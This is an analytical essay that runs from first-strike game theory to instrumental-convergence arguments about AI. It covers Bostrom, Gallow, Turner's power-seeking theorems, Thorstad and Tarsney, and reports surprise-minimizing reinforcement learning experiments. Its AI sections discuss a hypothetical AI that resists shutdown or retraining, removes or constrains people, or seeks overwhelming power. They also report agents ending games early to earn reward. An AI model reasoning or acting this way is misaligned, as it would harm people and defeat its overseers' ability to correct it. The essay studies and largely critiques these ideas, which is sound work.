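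In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1960) applies the same reasoning to nuclear war. His threshold, the "critical risk", is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. He warns that a new weapon can make war more likely by lowering this threshold. His example is a plan to put fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would do little to spoil a Soviet surprise attack, because the Soviet Union could destroy most of them at the outset, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging.

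In an illustrative case, the missiles might lower the Soviet Union's *a* from 0.6 to 0.58 and its *s* from 0.3 to 0.1, which would reduce the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Both sides would also know that the United States now had more to gain from striking first, so Soviet leaders might raise their estimate of *q* as well. Ellsberg thought missiles on submarines would have a better effect, because they could survive a surprise attack without adding much to America's ability to launch one. If they lowered *a* to 0.4 and left *s* at 0.3, the threshold would rise to about 0.83.

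### Two sides that fear each other

The argument so far assumes a fixed chance of enemy attack, but the enemy may be making the same calculation. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes a version of the paper, Schelling (1980) compares them to an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

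It seems that such fears should reinforce each other. Schelling tested this with a model in which each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it surprises the other, −0.5 if the other surprises it, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or accident, and both sides know these chances.

If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, a side that attacks can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a side that holds back can expect (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.7. Both therefore choose to hold back, and since each knows the other has made the same choice, neither has more to fear than the original 20 per cent. If either side's chance of attacking irrationally exceeds 50 per cent, the other should attack first, and the side with the high chance, knowing this, should attack too. The two sides therefore choose to attack only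 if the original risks justify it by themselves, and fear of the other side's fear doesn't gradually raise the danger.

The gradual build-up does occur between nervous people, because each may become more likely to shoot as he grows more frightened, even though he would rather not. Software doesn't get frightened, but Schelling found that an unreliable warning system could have the same effect on a rational decision-maker. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. For a given system, requiring less evidence before responding reduces the risk of missing a real attack but increases the risk of retaliating against a false alarm. A side that feels more threatened usually has reason to require less evidence. This makes it more dangerous to the other side, which then has reason to do the same.

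Suppose that each side's chance of attacking is 10 per cent plus some fraction of the other side's chance. If the fraction is one half, the chances settle at 20 per cent each, since 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2. If it is four fifths, they settle at 50 per cent, so small original risks could bring two careful mission optimizers to the threshold for deliberate attack in the earlier example.

In this model, uncertainty causes the danger, because perfect sensors would produce no false alarms, but neither side can remove it by looking after only its own safety. Schelling points out that both sides would often be safer with less sensitive systems, and that a richer side may even gain by paying to improve its opponent's alarm. But an agreement is hard to enforce, because each side can inspect the other's radar but not the instructions given to the people or programs that interpret it.

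Protecting the forces themselves is more reliable. Schelling argues that if each side is confident its weapons can survive an attack, it has little temptation to strike first and less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. He compares this with two gunfighters who would gain nothing by drawing first, because each is sure the other would live long enough to shoot back with steady aim.

### What a scout is worth

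Suppose the enemy will come by one of two equally likely roads, and a defender can guard only one. If he guesses, he succeeds half the time, so an attack with a 60 per cent chance of success is better. Now suppose he can first send a scout who will certainly find the right road, but doing so subtracts 0.1 from the value of the outcome, perhaps because the scout's unit will miss the battle. If success is worth 1, scouting and then guarding the right road is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the attack.

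The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by choosing after it learns something instead of before. The scout's report is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to a defender who would otherwise guess. Since he can attack instead, he should give up at most 0.4 to get it. With twelve roads, guessing would succeed only one time in twelve, but scouting would still give 0.9 if the scout could find the right road and the deduction for scouting stayed the same. Greater uncertainty therefore makes attacking look better compared with guessing, but not compared with scouting.

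Several things could bring the scout's value below the attack's:

- If the scout is right with probability *r*, the net value is *r* − 0.1, so *r* must exceed 0.7.
- If the enemy arrives before the scout returns with probability *d*, and the defender then has to guess, the net value is 0.9 − 0.5*d*, so *d* must be below 0.6.
- If the enemy can see which road the defender guards and still switch to the other, the report is worthless.

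Attacking may look better against an enemy who can switch roads, because it leaves him less time to change his mind. The defender could also avoid having to guess by keeping a reserve that can reach either road.

Information also has value in deciding whether to strike first. With the earlier numbers and a 50 per cent chance of enemy attack, the software succeeds 60 per cent of the time whether it attacks or waits. A perfect spy would let it attack when the enemy was about to attack and wait otherwise, raising its average success rate to (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.75, a gain of 15 percentage points. At a 25 per cent chance of enemy attack, the spy adds only 7.5 points, and if the software is already sure what the enemy will do, he adds nothing. Information is worth most when attacking and waiting have the closest chances of success, which is not always when uncertainty is greatest.

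Real warnings are far less reliable than a perfect spy. Suppose an enemy attack has a 5 per cent chance beforehand, and an alarm sounds for 90 per cent of real attacks but also on 10 per cent of occasions when no attack is coming. When it sounds, the probability of attack is

(0.05 × 0.9) / [(0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.1)] ≈ 0.32

A mission optimizer with a threshold of 0.5 would keep waiting and perhaps check again. With the threshold of 0.17 that came from more effective attacks, it would strike, even though about two in three alarms are false. Ellsberg likewise argues that vulnerable nuclear forces could make a strike look rational on the ambiguous evidence that any warning system occasionally produces.

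### Moving first when the other side can see it

Game theorists study a different advantage of going first, which comes from committing oneself before the other player chooses. They call the first player a Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains it with a small game, in which each pair of numbers gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

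| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays up, because she gets more that way whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so each gets 1. But if the leader can visibly commit to down, the follower does best by playing right, and the leader gets 2. Promising to choose down would not work, because she would then want to switch to up, and the follower knows it.

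She can do better still by committing to a random choice between up and down. If she commits to playing down with probability 0.51 and up with probability 0.49, the follower still prefers right, and her expected payoff is (0.49 × 3) + (0.51 × 2) = 2.49. The follower knows the probabilities but not the result, so the leader benefits from leaving her exact move unpredictable. If she plays down with probability exactly 0.5, the follower is indifferent between left and right. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) uses the standard definition of a leader's best commitment, which assumes that the follower breaks ties in her favour. She would then expect 2.5, but if he played left she would expect only 0.5, so a cautious leader would keep the probability of down slightly above 0.5.

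Going first can also be disastrous. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If they show their coins at the same time, each can win half the time by choosing at random, but a player who has to show his coin first always loses. The attacker and defender with two roads are playing the same game. If the defender sees the attacker commit to the northern road, he guards it and wins, and if the attacker sees the defender digging in there, he takes the southern road.

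Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Conitzer shows that in such games, a leader who commits to her best randomized strategy does exactly as well as she would if both players moved at the same time. Announcing that she will toss a coin therefore neither helps nor hurts her. Two armies with directly opposed missions are close to playing a zero-sum game, so neither should expect an advantage merely from moving first in the open. A surprise attack can bring an advantage because the enemy doesn't see it in time and may lose half his guns. The earlier calculation already includes those benefits in *a*.

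Commitment helps when the players' interests partly overlap, and the useful commitment is often to defend or deter. In an inspection game, an inspector decides how often to check and the other side decides whether to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) includes a version in which the inspector announces the probability of a check and is bound by it. He does better in this version than when both sides choose at the same time. Without the commitment, he would be tempted to save effort whenever he expected honesty, and the other side would know this.

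*Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) considers two commanders who divide limited forces among several battlefields. Going first can improve a much weaker commander's result many times over if he values a battlefield highly and his opponent cares little about it. When he openly commits troops there, his opponent has reason to put more forces elsewhere. But even after a large proportional gain, the weaker commander may still end up with very little.

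### The conditions for an offensive preference

A force that cares only about its mission would attack by choice in three kinds of situation. The mission may require something that waiting can't provide, such as territory the enemy holds. It may require a minimum result that no safe plan will achieve but an attack might. Or the force may be in enough danger to pass the threshold for striking first, and learning more or protecting itself may be too slow, expensive or unreliable to be a better option. In all three, the attack has to work against an enemy who may expect it.

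These conditions can justify a particular attack, but Posen and Snyder set out to explain doctrine, which a force adopts before it knows what crisis it will face. Suppose the chance of enemy attack will be 80 per cent in a quarter of crises and 10 per cent in the rest. With the same success rates as before:

- Always attacking succeeds in 60 per cent of crises.
- Always waiting succeeds in 73.5 per cent.
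- Attacking only in the dangerous crises succeeds in 78 per cent.

The best doctrine is to prepare for both attack and defence and choose when the crisis comes. If preparing for both lowered the chance of success by more than 4.5 percentage points, because units had less time to practise each plan, the force should adopt a defensive doctrine. A standing preference for attack would make sense only if the average danger were above 50 per cent and preparing for both reduced the chance of success too much. Some states may have been in that position, but it is far from general among armed forces.

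A long mission is more likely to favour attack, because small risks accumulate. Suppose the software must ensure that the province is in friendly hands at the end of a fixed period, the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of attacking each year, and a successful first strike would end the threat for good. The chance of at least one attack is about 49 per cent over 13 years, so the software should wait. Over 14 years it is about 51 per cent, so the software should strike at once, even though the enemy will probably not attack this year or next.

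The result also depends on how success is measured. If every year in which the province is free counts, rather than only its state at the end, waiting gives an average of about 10.0 free years out of 14 and striking gives 8.4. Attack becomes the better choice only when the mission lasts 30 years or more. Whoever writes the orders may therefore decide whether the software attacks, since the enemy and the weapons are the same in both cases.

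## Arguments that a goal-directed AI would make its surroundings predictable

Some writers on AI think the exact wording of a mission would matter much less for a highly capable system, because almost any goal would give it a reason to control its surroundings, including people, who are hard to predict.

### The interference argument

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, but that a machine will usually be more likely to achieve its goal, whatever it is, if it survives, keeps the same goal, reasons well, and has good technology and plenty of resources. He concludes that even a machine that wanted only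 to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system", and he notes that people might be among those threats.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to want its plans to work reliably. It would therefore favour fast plans, since a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. It would also favour plans that leave few relevant decisions to anyone else. They expect it to stop people from building rival systems or damaging its equipment.

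The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The system has a goal that depends on how the future goes, and it chooses whatever best serves that goal.
2. Other agents could get in its way by switching it off, changing its goal, building a rival or using resources it needs.
3. The system can't reliably predict what those agents will do.
4. A plan is more likely to succeed if it depends on fewer decisions by others.
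5. The system is able to remove or constrain the other agents.
6. Doing so serves the goal better than bargaining with them, avoiding them or putting up with them.

The second premise is about threat, while the third and fourth are about unpredictability. To see how much each contributes, suppose the program that runs a port could predict everyone perfectly.

| What people might do | Does perfect prediction remove the program's reason to control them? |
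|---|---|
| Switch it off or build a rival | Only if it foresees that they won't |
| Use land or electricity that it could use | No |
| Make choices that its schedule depends on | Often, because it can plan around them |

Bostrom's argument is mostly about threats and resources, so almost all of it would still hold if people were easy to predict. A program that knew the dockers would switch it off would have more reason to stop them than one that only thought they might. The danger also matters more than the uncertainty in deciding whether to strike first.

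Yudkowsky and Soares's point about other people's decisions holds for some plans but not others. If a plan needs the approval of five officials, each of whom independently says yes with probability 0.9, it succeeds only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent of the time, and the program would do better without them. But if the plan needs one spare part, and five suppliers each independently have a 50 per cent chance of delivering it, the plan succeeds 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent of the time. Removing suppliers would lower that chance, even though each one is unpredictable.

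Bostrom also describes a machine that gathers resources purely to reduce its own uncertainty. After making the 32 paperclips it was assigned, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, for as long as nothing else has a higher expected utility. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong, and each check finds and fixes 90 per cent of the remaining errors. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If checking has no drawbacks, the machine never has a reason to stop. If each check also lowers expected utility by as much as a 0.1-point drop in the chance of success would, the machine should stop after the first. Even a modest goal can therefore lead to endless uncertainty reduction, but only if the machine gives almost no weight to the resources it uses.

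Bostrom recognizes that his conclusions may not hold for every system. One that can't easily acquire more resources may do better to use what it has on its goal. He also says that nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations for a system that might face equally powerful competitors. The last premise, that controlling or removing other agents is better than the alternatives, therefore needs the most support.

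### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow (2024) objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Some reply that acquiring power and resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence without assuming something about its goals.

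*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that, even if many agents would pursue some power, the argument for catastrophe requires them to pursue so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might have similar reasons to leave people alone. This objection is weaker for a machine with only one goal, like Bostrom's pi calculator.

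### Choosing a goal at random

Gallow tests the thesis by asking what a superintelligence would probably do if nobody knew anything about its goal. He calls this imaginary agent Sia. Its goal assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for histories that satisfy Sia better. Gallow treats these numbers as random draws that meet three conditions:

- No history has a higher expected value than any other.
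- The value of a history is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it.
- Learning the value of one history gives no information about the value of another.

Given any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia will prefer the first under some goals and the second under others. This doesn't refute the thesis of instrumental convergence, which requires only that some acts be best more often than others.

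An act's expected utility differs from one random goal to another, and Gallow asks how widely. If the values all come from the same bell curve, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is proportional to

√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the act's possible histories. An act with one certain outcome has a spread of √1² = 1. With two equally likely outcomes, the spread is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, and with three it is about 0.58. An act with a larger spread leaves less up to chance. For *n* equally likely histories the formula gives 1/√*n*, so the spread falls as the number of bits of uncertainty rises.

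The table shows what follows, under Gallow's assumptions, if Sia has to choose among these three acts.

| The act leads to | Spread | Best | In the middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain history | 1 | 37.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Two equally likely histories | 0.71 | 32.4% | 35.2% | 32.4% |
| Three equally likely histories | 0.58 | 30.1% | 39.8% | 30.1% |

The value of an act with a certain outcome is the value of a single history, which may be very good or very bad for Sia's goal. The value of an act with three possible histories is the average of their values, which tends to be closer to the middle because the three are seldom all very good or all very bad. Acts with more extreme values are more often the best of several options, and also more often the worst. Gallow illustrates this with curves of three different widths, for which the chances of being chosen are about 38, 33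 and 29 per cent.

For any particular goal, Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility, and it has no dislike of risk. The bias toward predictable acts exists because an outside observer doesn't know the goal, and predictable acts are more often the best for a goal drawn at random. A general who attacks because a rehearsed plan is more likely to work prefers predictability for a different reason.

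The bias disappears if there are only two options. The difference between their expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative, so each is best for half of all random goals, however unpredictable one of them is. A machine with a random goal that could only attack or defend, the choice Posen and Snyder discuss, would therefore be equally likely to do either.

With more options, the strength of the bias depends on which acts are available. An act can't be best more than half the time, because it beats any single rival only half the time. Gallow also proves a minimum of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for *n* acts, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. Within these limits the effect can be large. Suppose one of ten acts has a certain outcome, and each of the others could lead to any of a hundred equally likely histories, which gives them a spread of 0.1. The certain act is then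 best for about 44 per cent of random goals, compared with 10 per cent without the bias.

### Would this bias favour removing people?

Gallow thinks it doesn't follow that Sia would lean towards eliminating humanity just because a world without people might seem to leave less up to chance.

He first points out that an act can become more likely and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500 million than a number like 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither. Sia would also have a vast number of possible plans, so a plan to kill everyone could be more likely than many of them and still be very improbable. This argument is convincing unless elimination is far more predictable than nearly everything else Sia could do, as it is in the example with ten acts.

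Gallow also distinguishes how predictable a world without people would be from how predictable the campaign to produce it would be. People would respond to an attack, and Sia's plan would have to depend on their response, which is the same problem the German army faced in March 1918.

Whether a campaign leaves more to chance than coexistence may depend on how far ahead one looks. Suppose a campaign could unfold in nine equally likely ways, after which everything would be perfectly predictable. Its spread is 1/√9 ≈ 0.33, where a lower number means more is left to chance. If people who were left alone made only one unpredictable choice among four possibilities, coexistence would have a spread of 0.5 and leave less to chance. But people keep making choices. If they made an equally unpredictable choice every year, the spread for coexistence would be 0.25 after two years and about 0.03 after five,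 so the campaign would leave less to chance.

The example is unfavourable to Gallow because it assumes that nothing unpredictable would happen once people were gone. He doubts this, partly because protecting Sia's life may leave more up to chance than ending it if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent. Making itself more intelligent may also leave more up to chance, since Sia can't tell in advance what it would choose afterwards. If predictability were all that mattered, Sia might do better to switch itself off than to fight humanity. The bias therefore gives no general support to the claim that an AI would remove other agents, but it could favour removal if the future without them were much easier to predict.

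### Keeping later choices open

Gallow finds another bias that is often stronger. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day Sia can either take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. If its goal is random, each prize is equally likely to be its favourite. It will take the first prize only if that is its favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it will wait on the first day. With a hundred prizes, the chance is 99 per cent.

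The result about two options still allows some first steps to be more likely than others. Any two complete plans, such as taking the third prize and taking the seventh, are equally likely to be the better one, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, so a machine with a random goal would probably wait. Similarly, if most of the best plans in some environment began with building better computers, such a machine would probably build them.

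Wanting to keep choices open could make Sia remove people who might switch it off. But Gallow argues that a future without humanity might contain fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on one another. A chess player whose opponent leaves the room has no more moves to make. (He could do something else with his evening, so the number of choices in an empty world is hard to estimate.)

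The bias favours acts that could lead to more choices, even if they might also lead to none, so it isn't a drive for survival either. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to many further choices and the safe option leads to none, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option if its goal is random.

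Sia's third bias, towards keeping its present goal, may be more relevant to conflict with people. Suppose Sia can keep its goal and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept a new goal that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps its goal, it can choose whichever of two histories it now values more, while changing its goal leads to only one history. If the three histories have independent random values, keeping the goal is better two-thirds of the time. An AI might therefore resist people who wanted to retrain it. Gallow accepts that this could make it somewhat more likely to act against humanity. But people might also help it achieve its goal, and he doesn't think this bias would necessarily outweigh the others in a realistic decision.

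### Whether goals are random

Gallow bases his case for random goals on Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals are independent. If knowing that a machine is intelligent reveals nothing about its goals, he reasons, people who build one without designing its goals should regard those goals as a random sample. But developers would know more about an AI than its intelligence, because they train it on particular tasks. A program trained to load ships may be more likely to have a goal related to ships than one related to the shape of the moon. Gallow acknowledges this concern and sets it aside to give Bostrom's argument a fair test. His results are therefore better evidence about whether the argument works on its own terms than about what a trained system would do.

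Gallow's third condition, that the values of different histories are independent, is a more serious problem. Two histories might differ only in whether a clerk in Lisbon drank coffee or tea one morning. The condition treats them as no more alike in value than a history full of paperclips and one with none, but an agent with almost any recognizable goal would value the coffee and tea histories nearly equally.

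The advantage of predictable acts shrinks if similar histories have similar values. Suppose the values of the histories that might follow any one act have a correlation of 0.9 instead of zero, while the values of histories that follow different acts remain uncorrelated. The spreads in the earlier table become 1, 0.975 and 0.966, and the chances of being best become 33.6, 33.3 and 33.1 per cent, so the bias almost disappears. An AI with such a goal would have little reason to care about unpredictable behaviour that didn't affect its goal. A pi calculator, for example, could ignore what the clerk eats for breakfast but not the chance that she will cut off its electricity, so the argument again depends on the premise about threats.

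Dropping the independence assumption also helps the sceptics' opponents. If a machine places a little value on each extra digit of pi, up to a billion, then more computers are useful across an enormous range of histories. Goals with this structure could make resources more attractive than they are to Gallow's Sia, even as they make predictability less attractive.

### Counting goals that favour power

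Before Gallow wrote, Alexander Turner and colleagues had published the best-known mathematical argument for power-seeking, in 2021. Thorstad gives a simplified account of it. An agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the largest total reward the agent could obtain starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets for already being in *s*, and E is an average over the reward functions it might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, and the first fraction keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. Roughly, a state has power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

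Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers all the options of another, perhaps under different labels, plus some more, it has at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards. "Most" is counted over the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose a far-sighted machine can enter either a shutdown state or any of nine other states, and must stay in the one it enters. If the ten rewards are all different, the shutdown state gets the highest in one-tenth of the shuffles, and the machine does better by avoiding shutdown in the other nine-tenths.

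The machine in this example avoids shutdown to keep its options open. It has no need to reduce uncertainty, because each act in Thorstad's simplified version has a single known result. The theorem also doesn't address contests with people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that a machine could avoid shutdown, or seek power in their sense, in order to save the whales, so wanting to be able to achieve one's goals doesn't amount to wanting to disempower humanity.

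He also questions whether counting states predicts behaviour. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with a place he calls Dreamland, which the machine can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the outside world still has nine, the highest reward is in Dreamland in about 91 per cent of shuffles. If the counting argument is sound, most machines would enter Dreamland, and the danger has an easy solution. If they would instead recognise that counting sheep is much the same as being switched off, the number of states does not reliably predict what they would do.

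A defender could say that the real world has far more states than any Dreamland that engineers could build, but would then need some way to decide which differences between states matter to the machine, because many real-world states also differ only in details like the clerk's breakfast. Gallow's assumption of independence raises the same difficulty.

Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling itself. He values helping an old lady across the road far more than robbing her. Swapping the two values would give him a robber's goals, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and he expects training to do something similar for an AI.

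This seems right about shuffling, but it shows only that the theorem doesn't predict an AI's goals, not that training will produce good ones. Thorstad's evidence that it will is fairly weak. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer in a conversation reveals little about what a system would do given a difficult task and the means to carry out its plans.

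Later theorists have tried to take training into account. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who considered only goals compatible with an agent's training and argued that an agent that learned one of them would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad's objection, because it rules out goals that training would have eliminated, but it still needs an assumption about which of the remaining goals the agent would learn. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimize reward, and it leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

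*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not establish that deployed systems will inevitably seek power. It describes them as relevant because they show that seeking power can be the best course for an agent that does not value power itself. A machine without anything like an officer's ambition could therefore have reason to avoid being switched off, though not necessarily to attack the people who might switch it off.

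### Power without independent values

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He thinks there is some truth in the claim that agents converge on power, and tries to prove it with weaker assumptions. He also gives an agent a random goal, but requires only that the method of choosing goals favour no outcome over another, rule out no goal in advance, and almost never produce an agent that values every outcome equally. The values of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

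In his framework, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first position. If the first position extends the range in every direction, so that any goal could benefit, the agent will almost certainly choose it. For example, more money might raise the chance of success whatever the agent's goal.

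Survival and free information both fit this pattern. A surviving agent can usually imitate a dead one by doing nothing. An agent that learns something can always act as it would have acted in ignorance, so learning never takes away an option, which is why the scout was valuable in the earlier example. Tarsney's framework therefore supports learning as a way of reducing uncertainty more directly than it supports removing other agents, who might have done something useful. An AI that killed the port's engineers, for example, would lose the option of asking them to repair a crane.

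Power and predictability can also conflict. Tarsney shows that an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful position. If that position would improve all of the agent's prospects, the agent will always accept a small enough risk to reach it. A power-seeking machine might therefore give up a predictable situation for the chance of a better one.

Tarsney's weaker assumptions don't completely solve the problem with the clerk's breakfast. He allows the values of outcomes to be related, but his method must treat all outcomes alike, so the values of two nearly identical outcomes can't be more closely related than those of two very different ones. He also recognizes that real choices usually open some possibilities while closing others. In many such cases, neither option is more powerful than the other, and the theory can't be used to predict the agent's choice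 unless its goal is known. Removing people would often be a choice of this kind.

He thinks the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. One of Gallow's examples suggests why. If Sia could make any outcome certain, and cared only about outcomes, then whatever its goal, no uncertain act would be better than guaranteeing the outcome it valued most. Certainty is valuable here because Sia chooses what will be certain, and a predictable world in which it couldn't achieve its goal would be no use to it. To get that much control, Sia might first have to overcome people who opposed this, and it couldn't be sure how they would respond.

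## Systems built to minimize surprise

Bostrom, Gallow and Tarsney imagine machines that pursue some other goal, but researchers have also built agents whose goal is predictability itself. The behavior of these agents shows what a preference for predictability leads to, which may be attacking the source of a disturbance, hiding from it, or something else. Because their designers gave them that preference, their behavior can't show what mission optimization alone would produce.

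### Rewarding the familiar

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward and letting it find out which actions earn more. The reward is usually for success at a task, such as points in a game. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, replaced it with a reward for familiarity. Their method, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, works like this:

1. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as the squares of a Tetris board, and acts.
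2. It calculates how probable the resulting state is, using a model of the states it has met so far in this run.
3. Its reward is the logarithm of that probability. Surprise is the same number with the sign reversed, so likely states earn more and surprise the agent less.
4. It adds the new state to its records and updates the model.
5. Over many runs, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward in total.

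In Tetris, the model is the share of time each square has held a block. If a square has been full 10 per cent of the time, finding it empty adds ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 to the reward, and finding it full adds ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. New pieces keep falling, so the agent earns more reward if it clears rows and keeps the board looking much the same.

The policy also depends on the model's current contents, which lets the agent accept surprise now to gain familiarity later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter. Building it is unfamiliar, but the finished shelter protects the robot from the weather.

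They tested the method in Tetris, in two scenarios from the video game Doom where enemies throw fireballs, and on a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to keep its balance at the edge of a cliff, on a moving treadmill, and on a pedestal while objects flew at it. For comparison, they trained two kinds of novelty-seeking agent, which earn rewards for surprise, and an "oracle" that learned from the real task reward.

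After 3,000 rounds of training, the surprise minimizer played Tetris without dying, about as well as the oracle. It also learned to dodge fireballs in Doom, and its robot fell less often. The novelty seekers did worse as training went on, building ever stranger piles of blocks in Tetris and making their robots jump off the cliff.

Rewarding an agent only for avoiding surprise did not always work. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, which can escape to a safe room through doors that change position between runs. The agent didn't explore enough to reach the room until the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. It then learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in each run in exchange for much less later.

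### Surroundings that change by themselves

Berseth and colleagues chose these tests because things go wrong in them even if the agent does nothing in particular. They call such environments unstable, and measure instability by comparing the variety (entropy) of the states that different agents encounter. The table shows how much higher or lower the entropy was for two trained agents than for an agent acting at random. A negative sum of the two differences indicates an unstable environment.

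| Game | Novelty seeker | Surprise minimizer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | +1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

Random play in Tetris already produces almost as much variety as deliberate novelty seeking, and only skilful play reduces it. In Berzerk, random play is nearly as orderly as the surprise minimizer's, so that agent has little variety left to remove. Gravitar fits the scheme less well, because the surprise minimizer cut variety there by more than it did in Tetris. The game counts as stable only because novelty seeking raised variety by an even larger amount.

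Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built two small worlds to test agents of this kind. In one, butterflies move at random, and the surprise minimizer learns to catch them. The butterflies pose no threat and use nothing the agent needs. It removes them only because they move unpredictably. In the other, a maze where nothing moves except the agent, the same kind of agent stands still and never reaches the goal. The surprise minimizer also scored zero in the Atari game Freeway. An agent that maximized surprise solved the maze but avoided the butterflies.

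Hugessen and colleagues then let an agent choose between minimizing and maximizing surprise. After each run, it compares the variety it met, measured as entropy, with what a random agent would meet, and favours whichever objective makes the larger percentage difference. It therefore learns to make its world either more or less orderly, depending on which it can change more. If a random agent's entropy is 10, a minimizer's is 9 and a maximizer's is 16, the differences are 10 and 60 per cent, so the agent will learn to seek surprise. This agent solved the maze and, on a large map, caught more than half the butterflies. On a small map, where even a random agent caught most of them, it learned to avoid them.

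Agents that minimize surprise don't necessarily try to survive. In Doom, Berseth and colleagues' agents learned to end each game as soon as possible because the next one began in a familiar state, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents stacked pieces in a single tower to lose quickly, until the researchers let the run continue after a loss.

### Hiding, watching and stopping

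Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, studied agents that see only what is near them. Unlike an agent that sees its whole world, these agents can escape a disturbance by looking away. One of the tests has an empty room and a busy room where particles move about. An agent that gets close to a particle can "tag" it, which stops the particle permanently.

Suppose there is one particle, which jumps at random among four places. Ignoring whatever happens on the way there, the agent's long-run situation, in bits, is:

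| What the agent does | Surprise in what it sees | Uncertainty about where the particle is now | Variety of places the particle occupies over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sits in the empty room | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Watches the particle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stops the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

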